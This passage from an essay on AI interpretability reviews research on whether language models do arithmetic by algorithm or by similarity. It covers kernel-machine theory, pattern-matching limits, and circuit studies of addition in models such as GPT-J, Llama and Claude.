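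Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, gives the example of the sigmoid function, which many networks apply to the output of a unit and which can act like rounding. Inputs of 0.5 and 1 give 0.62 and 0.73, but inputs of 8 and 9 both give almost exactly 1, so the function can be graded in one range and nearly all-or-nothing in another. Boleda argues that language models use this property to handle grammar in a nearly discrete way and word meaning in a graded way. In one example, researchers changed the value of a single unit in a translation network, and its Spanish for "The interested parties" changed from "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interesados". Every word switched from feminine to masculine, and the meaning of "parties" changed to political parties.

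A reviewer objected that nobody had shown that such units work as symbols in a larger sense, or that they support general rules and logical inference. Boleda accepts that the evidence on this is preliminary. The units also look quite different from the symbols that McCoy and colleagues describe, which are spread over a whole vector, so editing one symbol changes every number in the vector.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

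Griffiths and colleagues locate symbols elsewhere, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level covers how those representations and processes are physically realised. In the case of addition, the fact that 478 and 356 make 834 belongs to the computational level. Long addition and the circle method differ at the algorithmic level. Pencil marks, brain cells and computer chips belong to the implementation level.

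They argue that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, because neural networks now show comparable abilities. They argue that symbols remain necessary at the computational level, because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and networks show these abilities only after training on data that such systems produced.

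Someone who doubts that language models learn abstract algorithms can accept this view, because generalising by similarity would also approximate an algorithm very well on numbers like those in the training data. The view doesn't imply that the approximation would hold for numbers far from that data.

Griffiths and colleagues also wrote that reviving the case for symbols at the algorithmic level would require new kinds of evidence, or a deeper understanding of how networks implement symbolic systems. McCoy, who co-wrote both papers, has since helped provide some such evidence, at least for representations.

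### Symbols on paper

Andrew Lampinen argues in a 2026 essay for Infinite Faculty that symbols belong mainly outside the head. People are good at recognising patterns and not especially good at logic. Writing equations turns a hard inference into a series of steps that are each easy to see. With practice, people internalise part of the system and can do simple cases without paper, though imperfectly. Lampinen traces these ideas to connectionist work of the 1980s and argues that language models do mathematics in much the same way.

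One piece of evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard working in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure helped. But the underlying language models also improved that year, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

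The rest of the argument is based on human error. If people reasoned with an internal symbol system, they should apply a rule consistently once they knew it. Lampinen reports that adults who learn something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90 per cent of the time, as people did in Lake and Baroni's later study. In Lampinen's first study, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, the family of structures that includes addition modulo 113, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, and published many flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture before an AI model showed it to be false.

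Griffiths and colleagues add that people, like language models, let their beliefs about the world affect whether they judge an argument to be valid. People also lose track of grammatical sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased ate died".

A defender of rules can attribute many of these errors to performance. Someone baffled by the sentence about the rat can work it out with a pencil, which suggests that memory was the problem. The study of cyclic groups is harder to explain this way, because most participants never learned the rule. But failing to learn one rule doesn't show that people haven't learned others, such as long addition. Still, if we grant people an ability despite their errors, we can't deny it to a model because of unreliability alone.

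A defender of rules could also object to Lampinen's account because long addition requires binding digits to roles, even when a person does it on paper. Lampinen could reply that 7 + 5 is a familiar pattern wherever it appears on the page. They would then disagree about whether recognising a pattern in any position, with any digits, is a way of following a rule or an alternative to it.

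## Whether generalising by similarity excludes having a rule

The sceptical argument assumes that a system that generalises by similarity can't also have an algorithm. A mathematical result about training casts doubt on this, because it suggests that nearly every neural network generalises by similarity in one sense, including the networks that learned to add.

### A network as a sum of similarities

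Most networks learn by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that if the adjustments are small enough, the trained network's output for an input *x* is

$$y(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b$$

The sum runs over the training examples. *K* measures how similar *x* is to each one, *a* reflects how strongly the errors on that example influenced the network during training, and *b* is the output for *x* before training. A program of this form, called a kernel machine, stores its training examples and compares each new input with all of them, much like the exemplar model that Hofmann and colleagues fitted to GPT-J.

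The unusual part is what *K* measures. For any input, we can work out how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly. These numbers form a list called the gradient, written ∇*y*. Two inputs are similar if the weight changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other, and *K* adds up this similarity over the whole course of training:

$$K(x,x_i)=\int \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)\,dt$$

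The proof tracks the network's output for *x* through training. An adjustment that reduces the error on one example also shifts the output for *x*, in proportion to how similar that example is to *x* at that point in training. The final output is the starting output plus all these shifts.

A model can fit the formula and also follow a rule. Domingos concluded that deep networks memorise their training examples and use them directly to make predictions, and doubted that they discover new ways of representing data. Suppose, though, that a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and its output is that weight times its input. We train it on two examples, 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, until the weight reaches 2. The similarity of two inputs is then their product, and the values of *a* for the two examples are 0.2 and 0.6. For the input 1,000, the formula gives 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 3,000 = 2,000. The model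 compares each input with two training examples, and it also doubles every number exactly, however far that number is from 1 and 3.

### Weights that depend on the question

In an ordinary kernel machine, the values of *a* are fixed once training ends. In Domingos's formula, as he pointed out, they depend on *x*, because each value is an average of the errors on one example over training, weighted most heavily towards the moments when that example was most similar to *x*. An example's importance can therefore change from one question to the next. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) describes this as difficult to interpret.

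Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, argue correctly that the original formula describes a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step, rather than a single one. They also derive an exact formula with fixed weights that meets this objection, for networks that choose among categories, as a language model chooses among tokens. Their formula allows training steps of ordinary size, but it requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input.

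### Similarity that the network learns

Even the repaired formula doesn't limit a network to surface resemblance, because *K* depends on the network's weights and how they changed during training. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be very similar by this measure however far apart they are.

Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 64 binary digits, each containing exactly two 1s. The network had to decide whether the middle of the string lay between the two 1s. Comparing the raw strings doesn't solve this task, because two strings at the same distance from a third can have different answers. The researchers used plain gradient descent, as the theorem requires, and 1,024 training examples. The network then gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible strings.

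In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a kernel machine on modular addition. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose from near zero to 100 per cent once it had learned a suitable measure of similarity. They also proved that a kernel machine with the right measure, trained on every case, is equivalent to the circle method.

Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos because of another experiment, in which a network had to read 128 binary digits and report at each position whether the number of 1s so far was odd. One design learned this from strings with ten 1s and made almost no errors on strings with twenty. When the researchers slightly enlarged one of its components, it no longer learned the task. They took this as evidence that networks learn only by similarity. But if Domingos's formula describes the failed design, it also describes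 the successful one, so it can't explain the difference. The experiment is better evidence that gradient descent finds algorithms unreliably.

### Between the training points or beyond them

A common version of the similarity view is that networks do well between their training points and badly beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this with the standard geometric definition. An input lies between the training points if it is a weighted average of them, as 5 is of 3 and 9. Predicting the answer for such an input is called interpolation, and for any other input, extrapolation.

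When each input consists of many numbers, interpolation requires an enormous training set. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts the threshold at roughly 11 trillion examples for points spread evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions. They also checked three standard image collections, using the vectors that a trained network produced for the images. Even when they kept only 30 of the 512 numbers in each vector, only 14 per cent of the test images in one collection lay between the training images, and at most 1 per cent in the other two. Image networks still work well, so they concluded that whether a network is interpolating does not predict how well it generalises.

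Their result doesn't show that networks can generalise far beyond their training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation but calls its extent "significant yet limited". The definition of extrapolation also doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones in arithmetic. No ten-digit binary number is a weighted average of others, so every new one counts as extrapolation. This includes both even numbers, like those Marcus trained his copying network on, and odd numbers, which the network failed to copy.

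### Adding with a table of 200 cases

A system can do long addition by similarity. A single column has only 200 possible cases, because each of its two digits can take ten values and the incoming carry is 0 or 1. Suppose the system stores all 200, each with the digit to write and the carry to pass on. To add two numbers, it lines up their ones digits and starts at the right with a carry of 0. At each column, it finds the most similar stored case, copies its digit and carry, and moves one column to the left.

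Adding 478 and 356 takes three look-ups in the table and gives 834. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes about a thousand look-ups in the same table. The answer is right at any length because the carry into the first column is correct, and whenever the carry into a column is correct, the table gives the correct digit and the correct carry for the next column.

Each look-up treats a new case like the most similar stored case, which is what generalising by similarity means. But the system as a whole is an algorithm, and it depends on more than the table.

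| Part | Contribution | Example of what goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Applies the same 200 cases to every column | A system with a separate table for each of three columns has nothing to consult for the fourth |
| Carry | Passes one piece of information to the next column | 478 + 356 gives 724 |
| Alignment | Pairs digits that have the same place value | 478 + 56, lined up on the left, gives 1038, not 534 |
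| Exact matching | Prevents a similar case from replacing the right one | 446 + 554 can give 999, not 1000 |

The last error would occur if the table lacked 6 + 4 with no carry. The nearest cases differ from it by one in a digit or in the carry, so they total 9 or 11 and all give a wrong answer. If the system copies the answer for 5 + 4, it writes 9 and carries nothing, and the mistake spreads to all the other digits.

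The exemplar model can match exactly if influence falls steeply enough with distance. If *s* in its formula is 0.2 and distance is the total difference in digits and carry, a case at distance 1 has 1/148 of the influence of an exact match. All 199 other cases together have less than 4 per cent of the exact match's influence, so the exact match always outweighs them. But if the model also counts occurrences, as the version that best matched GPT-J does, a neighbouring case that occurred 1,000 times would outweigh an exact match that occurred once by nearly seven to one. The same kind of model can therefore follow the rule or break it, depending on how steeply influence falls with distance and whether the model counts occurrences.

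A defender of rules could reply that the loop is itself a rule, and that generality depends on it. Marcus said much the same about the copying unit that moves from digit to digit. But the instructions for the loop can also go in a table. A Turing machine looks up the entry for its current state and the symbol it is reading, and that entry specifies what to write, where to move and which state comes next. Papazov and colleagues extracted a table of this kind from their trained adding network. A table can't supply the repetition, or the arrangement that applies the same entries to every column. The defender is right that generality depends on these, but both are compatible with using similarity at every step.

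### How far substitution can reach

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied what a learner can do without such a loop. They define pattern matching as replacing one part of an input with an equivalent one. Two parts count as equivalent if they led to the same answer in at least *k* shared contexts and never led to different answers in the same context.

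Suppose a learner has seen 28 + 16 = 44 and 27 + 17 = 44. The ones digits 8 and 6 behave like 7 and 7 in these sums. If the learner has also seen 58 + 36 = 94, it can replace 8 and 6 with 7 and 7 to infer that 57 + 37 = 94, without knowing how to add. The coverage of a training set is every input that a learner can reach from an observed one through a chain of such replacements. Pattern matching provides no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

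To study this ability alone, Chang and colleagues used tasks with no arithmetic regularities. In the simplest task, one random table mapped two input symbols to a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second table mapped that symbol and a third input to the answer. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a small transformer did no better than chance outside the coverage, however long it trained. No learner could have done better there, because the answers depended on random table entries that had never appeared in training.

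Within the coverage, accuracy was higher for inputs whose equivalences were supported by more shared contexts. With 5,000 examples, one shared context was enough to bring every test input of the relevant kind within the coverage, but the network needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right. Chang and colleagues proved that, for a learner of this kind, the number of examples required grows roughly as the number of symbols raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as many examples. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights did not lower the exponent.

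Pattern matching did worse in another task, where the second symbol helped to determine the intermediate symbol and also entered the final step directly. Two pairs with the same intermediate symbol were then interchangeable only if they also shared their second symbol. After extremely long training on most of the possible combinations, the network reached 96 per cent accuracy, but it had formed separate internal codes for the same intermediate symbol, depending on the second symbol. Training on written intermediate steps reduced the data required but did not remove this problem.

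Chang and colleagues distinguish two other kinds of generalisation, which can go beyond the coverage. The first relies on a general property of an operation. A learner that knows that order doesn't matter in addition can get 5 + 3 from 3 + 5, so it needs only 110 column cases instead of 200. The second, which they call shared-operator generalisation, reuses one operation in different positions, as the loop does with its table. Their definition of coverage applies only to inputs of a fixed length, so adding numbers longer than any in training requires the second kind.

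Coverage also depends on how we describe the inputs. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) applies a related measure to COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas. In all seven types of test that change a phrase's grammatical position, coverage rises from zero to almost complete when the inputs are described more abstractly. But high coverage alone doesn't make a description good, because the description can be too coarse, like one that treats 445 and 446 as the same number.

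Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested small transformers on new combinations of familiar operations, such as sorting a string and then keeping only its vowels. Transformers trained to give the final result directly were about 70 per cent accurate when every new combination had the same overall effect as one from training, and 4 per cent accurate when none did. Those that wrote out each intermediate result did much better, but they too became less accurate as the operations moved to positions where they had been rare in training. The loop in long addition treats every column alike, so its accuracy does not depend on where a column is.

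### Matching on structure

Arrangements can also be similar when their parts have almost nothing in common. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models passages in which invented words replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words. Word order, grammatical endings and small words such as "the" remained. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

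The model can't have encountered these invented words before, so it must have relied on the pattern around them. In a sports report published on the day of the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised an American football player with 88 receptions for 884 yards and a one-year deal worth $12 million. The numbers, which were still in the text, helped to identify the subject. But Gemini named the wrong teams and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth".

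Another passage was about whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, with nearly all the rest of the story intact.

So a model that generalises by similarity need not depend on shared words. However, these translations are much less exact than arithmetic requires. "Spare" is a good guess for "second", but there is no equally good guess for a digit. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw a similar contrast with a calculator, which follows the same procedure whatever values it adds. They argue that people don't naturally think that way either. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, but often mistook numbers like 798 for odd. They see pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence.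 Like Lampinen, they argue that people extend it with tools such as mathematical notation.

### When the inference holds

Generalising by similarity does rule out having an algorithm if a system compares whole problems by their surface features, relies mainly on the nearest ones and answers after a single comparison. Such a system can't add numbers of every length, because any finite set of stored sums leaves some sums without a close enough neighbour. Marcus's argument works against a language model of this kind.

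The argument that generalising by similarity excludes having a rule doesn't work against a system that splits a problem into parts, matches each part exactly and uses the same stored cases in every position. A sceptic has to show that one of these abilities is missing or unreliable. Frequency affects GPT-J's answers, and GPT-4 is affected by how probable an answer is, which is evidence that matching is not always exact. These effects don't show whether either model also lacks a loop.

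It also matters how many times a system can repeat a step. A system that can repeat a step only 30 times might have an algorithm for numbers of up to 30 digits but none for longer ones. A language model has such a limit in a single pass, but writing out its working can lift this limit.

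## How language models add in a single pass

A language model that answers "478 + 356 =" without written working must compute 834 in a single pass through its layers. Researchers who have traced this computation in pretrained models largely agree on how it works. A few attention components copy the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, and simple units called neurons, in the middle and later layers, compute the answer there. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, Nikankin and colleagues could read the correct answer off the vector at that position from layer 16 onwards.

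The disagreement is about what those neurons do, and whether it amounts to an algorithm.

### A vote among pattern detectors

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. They used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems whose answers fit in one token, and kept only those the model answered correctly.

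They first located a circuit, then tested it by replacing the values of every component outside it with averages over many arithmetic problems, so that those components carried no information about the current problem. They measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer, on a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model). The circuit alone scored 0.96.

In the later layers of the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. Many respond to a pattern that a person can recognise, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range, and some directly raise the probability of the answers that fit. The researchers listed such patterns and used a program to compare them with each neuron's responses. The program found a match for 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons they examined per operation.

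Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. Several patterns support each answer, so losing one did not make accuracy collapse. When the researchers switched off neurons for several of a problem's patterns, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

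Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Each neuron adds a small amount of support to many answers, and the model outputs the answer with the most total support. On average, slightly more neurons were relevant to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support in total. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually over training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. Nanda and colleagues' small network, by contrast, memorised first and then switched to its method based on circles.

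The causal tests are good evidence that these neurons matter and that many of them have specific functions, but weaker evidence that they are only a bag with no larger organisation. A study that classifies neurons one at a time can miss how they work together.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using some of the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

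They propose that the models represent a number *a* by its position along a line and around several circles at once. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Their formula for the model's vector is

$$h(a)=C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]$$

The matrix *C* turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector of the right size. The four periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point.

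To add, the model would combine the angles of the two numbers on each circle, as in the clock method of the small networks. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Numbers near 95 |

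Only 95 fits every row well, apart from numbers a hundred away, which the position on the line can exclude.

In the main causal test, the researchers gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced its vector for that number with the helix formula's vector for *a*, and measured how much the score of the answer to *a* + *b* rose. In GPT-J, at the layer where each method worked best, the helix formula achieved 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the model's real vector for *a*. A formula that used powers of *a* instead of circles achieved 37 per cent. The helix formula stopped working when the researchers fitted it to the numbers in a random order, so its success wasn't just due to having many adjustable values.

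The researchers then traced the process through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later neurons convert it into an answer. When they held all but about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons at their average values, the model could still complete 80 per cent of the problems. When they also replaced the inputs to that 1 per cent with values from periodic formulas, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

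A simpler design would place numbers along a line and add their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and found an almost perfect fit, but for sums up to 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The circles with short periods help because they place neighbouring numbers far apart. Consecutive numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so an error of one degree does no harm there. On the circle with period 100 they are only 3.6° apart, so the same error is more than half of the 1.8° needed to reach the midpoint between one number and the next.

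The researchers show that the models represent the two numbers as helices and produce a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that combines the first two helices into the third. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities found in small networks. The helix for the sum fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and the researchers think Llama probably uses additional methods.

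Hofmann and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-J, on invented adjectives. If both studies are right, it forms nouns by analogy with frequent words but adds small numbers by something much closer to a procedure. How it handles one task is then a poor guide to how it handles the other.

### Wrong by exactly ten

GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't just estimate the size of a sum and give the nearest number it can manage. If it did, most errors would be off by one or two. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in another 27.9 per cent. An error of exactly 10 leaves the last digit right, as in an answer of 85 for 36 + 59.

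The errors of 10 are more likely to come from converting the helix into an answer than from failing to carry. Most of the final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the scores for 85 and 105 rise along with the score for 95. The scores also slope slightly downwards as the numbers get larger, which explains why low answers are more common than high ones. If the model were failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common.

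So an error that looks like a missed carry can come from a method that doesn't carry. This also makes the errors of the larger Qwen2.5 models, which were off by multiples of ten, weaker evidence that those models use a procedure like long multiplication.

### Separate neurons for ones, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argue that models work digit by digit even when they receive and produce whole numbers as single tokens. They cite earlier work showing that researchers can read a number's digits from a model's vectors more reliably than its overall value, and ask whether the model also calculates with those digits.

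They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B on three-digit additions and subtractions. For comparison, they also tested Gemma 2 9B, which uses one token per digit. For each column, they looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in that column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the ones column, so a neuron that responds similarly to all three may belong to the group for that column.

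The causal test moved one group's activity from one problem to another. The model ran on 347 + 231 = 578, with its ones group's activity replaced by that from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer should then change from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the second problem.

This happened often, but not reliably. The model switched to exactly the predicted answer in between 7.5 per cent of cases, for the tens digit in subtraction by Llama3-70B, and 68.5 per cent, for the hundreds digit in addition by Llama3-8B. The changes were fairly specific, because the intended answer usually gained far more probability than other mixtures of the two results. But the groups are very large. In Llama3-8B, an average of about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one group, so the test changes a great deal of activity at once.

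None of those problems required a carry, and without carries three-digit addition is three separate one-digit sums. Baeumel and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the inserted ones digits produced a carry. They took the ones activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231. If the ones group handled its own carry, the answer would be 582. But 572, the answer without the carry, gained much more probability. The carry must come from somewhere else in the network, and the researchers didn't locate where.

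### A rough total and a last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers approximated the network with more interpretable components, called features, and traced how these influenced one another and the answer. They found that the model uses two paths in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which leads to a feature for a total ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The traced paths don't carry a 1 from the ones column, because the rough total already includes its effect.

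The table entry for 6 and 9 also becomes active when the sum isn't written out, such as when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, where the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit came from 9 + 9.

When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which doesn't match the traced paths. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them in training without such explanations. If so, a model's description of its method is poor evidence for the method, even when the answer is correct.

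Anthropic does not report what overall share of Claude's addition these paths explain, and warns that its research method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so it could have missed a carry. Claude's approach also works for 36 + 59 only because a rough total can be accurate to within five. For two 100-digit numbers, an estimate that accurate would be nearly as hard to find as the sum itself.

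### Looking one digit ahead

A model with one token per digit has a different problem, because it must commit to the first digit of the answer before it writes the others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such models look only one column to the right to decide whether a carry is coming. Call the total of the digits in that column *t*. The rule considers two possible carries:

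$$c\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the largest carry that could arrive from further right, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The carry is certain if the two values agree, and otherwise the model guesses.

| Sum | Tens total | Carry if none arrives from the ones | Carry if 1 arrives from the ones | First digit |
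|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 + 356 = 834 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 or 4 |

In the second sum, 7 + 5 in the ones column makes 12, which carries 1 into the tens. The tens then total 10 and carry 1 into the hundreds, so the answer begins with 4. A model that works out the carry from the tens digits alone gets a total of 9, which leaves both 3 and 4 possible as the first digit. Quirke and colleagues' small networks also treat a total of 9 as a special case, but they then check whether a carry arrives from further right.

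The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on specially chosen sums. Both models did well on the first digit of the answer except when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not there was a carry. The researchers also tried to read the later digits from the models' vectors while the models were producing the first digit. At every layer, they recovered the ones digit in fewer than 24 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

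They calculate that the rule would get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the measured scores of 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. But they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The most common total is 9, since ten of the hundred pairs of digits add up to it, so with random digits the rule should be right only 95 per cent of the time. Three of the four measured scores are higher, which suggests that the models do somewhat better than a coin toss on the hard cases. The specially chosen sums are better evidence for the rule than the match in overall accuracy.

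Adding more numbers makes the problem worse. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits total 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units. Baeumel and colleagues found that as the number of addends increased, the accuracy of the first digit fell roughly in line with the rule, though somewhat faster with eight or more addends.

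Llama-3 largely avoids the problem in three-digit sums because it produces all three digits of the answer as one token. The problem returns when the answer takes more than one token. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write 223 first. The last digit of that token depends on whether the hundreds carry, and because 3 + 6 makes 9, they carry only if the tens do. Llama-3's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for sums of this type. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead, but Bie and colleagues also found carry errors in leading models of 2025.

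### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the neurons involved. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the twelve months in a circle, so it could in principle find the answer by rotating August six places to February. Small networks use this kind of rotation to add modulo 113.

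Llama instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by moving part of the model's internal state between the two kinds of question. When they inserted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They also did the reverse, inserting the state from the question about August into an ordinary sum, and the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It gave one of these two predicted numbers in over 60 per cent of these reverse tests, and it never answered with a month.

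Llama sometimes computes the right sum but gives the wrong final answer. It often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. For the months questions it got wrong, the transfer to an ordinary sum still produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. The researchers did not work out how Llama converts a total such as 14 into February, the step at which it seems to fail on many of these questions.

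Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86 per cent. The rest of the network was intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons are not a complete adding circuit. The model also uses these neurons for addition with months, weekdays and hours.

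The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, each neuron pushes the vector in some direction on the circle with that period, and the two inputs determine how strongly it pushes. The pushes add up to an arrow that points to the answer's position on the circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrow on the circle with period 5 points to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Two neurons handle odd and even totals. Switching off only those two moves some probability from the correct answer to the numbers on either side of it, which have the wrong parity.

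These neurons also partly resolve the question that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, and a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each number. One combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But in ordinary sums, both readings depend on both numbers, so the exact calculation there is still unclear.

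Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, describes the result as a general-purpose addition module. It is general in one important respect, since August and 8 can both fill the role of a number to add. This is a form of variable binding, which goes well beyond matching a new question to similar-looking ones. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, small totals and questions that count forwards. When they tried to set the total by adjusting the circles directly, they had to multiply the adjustment by ten, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

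### One mechanism at different scales

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the accounts describe the computation at different levels. In the table for 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 corresponds to Claude's last-digit path, and the circle with period 100 corresponds to its rough total. A neuron that responds to odd results looks like a heuristic when viewed alone, but it is also part of the circle with period 2. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can be described as heuristics or as parts of circles, since each neuron responds to a pattern in the inputs and the neurons in each cluster add up to a position on a circle.

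Baeumel and colleagues similarly propose that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small exploratory study, they found that a neuron for even results belonged to the ones group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

However, the accounts don't fully agree. In the carry test, the original answer was 578 and the inserted last digit was 2. A model that combined a rough total with a last digit should be more likely to answer 582 than 572, because 582 is closer to 578. The shift towards answers like 572 is better explained by a model computing the tens digit separately. But GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 show no link with carrying, which is hard to explain if it adds column by column. The models may add in different ways. Their tasks also differ, because Llama-3 must produce a three-digit answer in one pass, while Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B need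 only the next digit.

The evidence also varies in strength. Researchers can identify important neurons without explaining how they combine, and the percentages measure different things. A circuit that preserves 96 per cent of a model's preference for correct answers may still contain thousands of neurons that nobody understands, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the model's method of addition has been explained. The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers correctly predict a specific new answer, such as 573, 1998 or February, because few rival explanations would lead to the same prediction.

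### When heuristics become an algorithm

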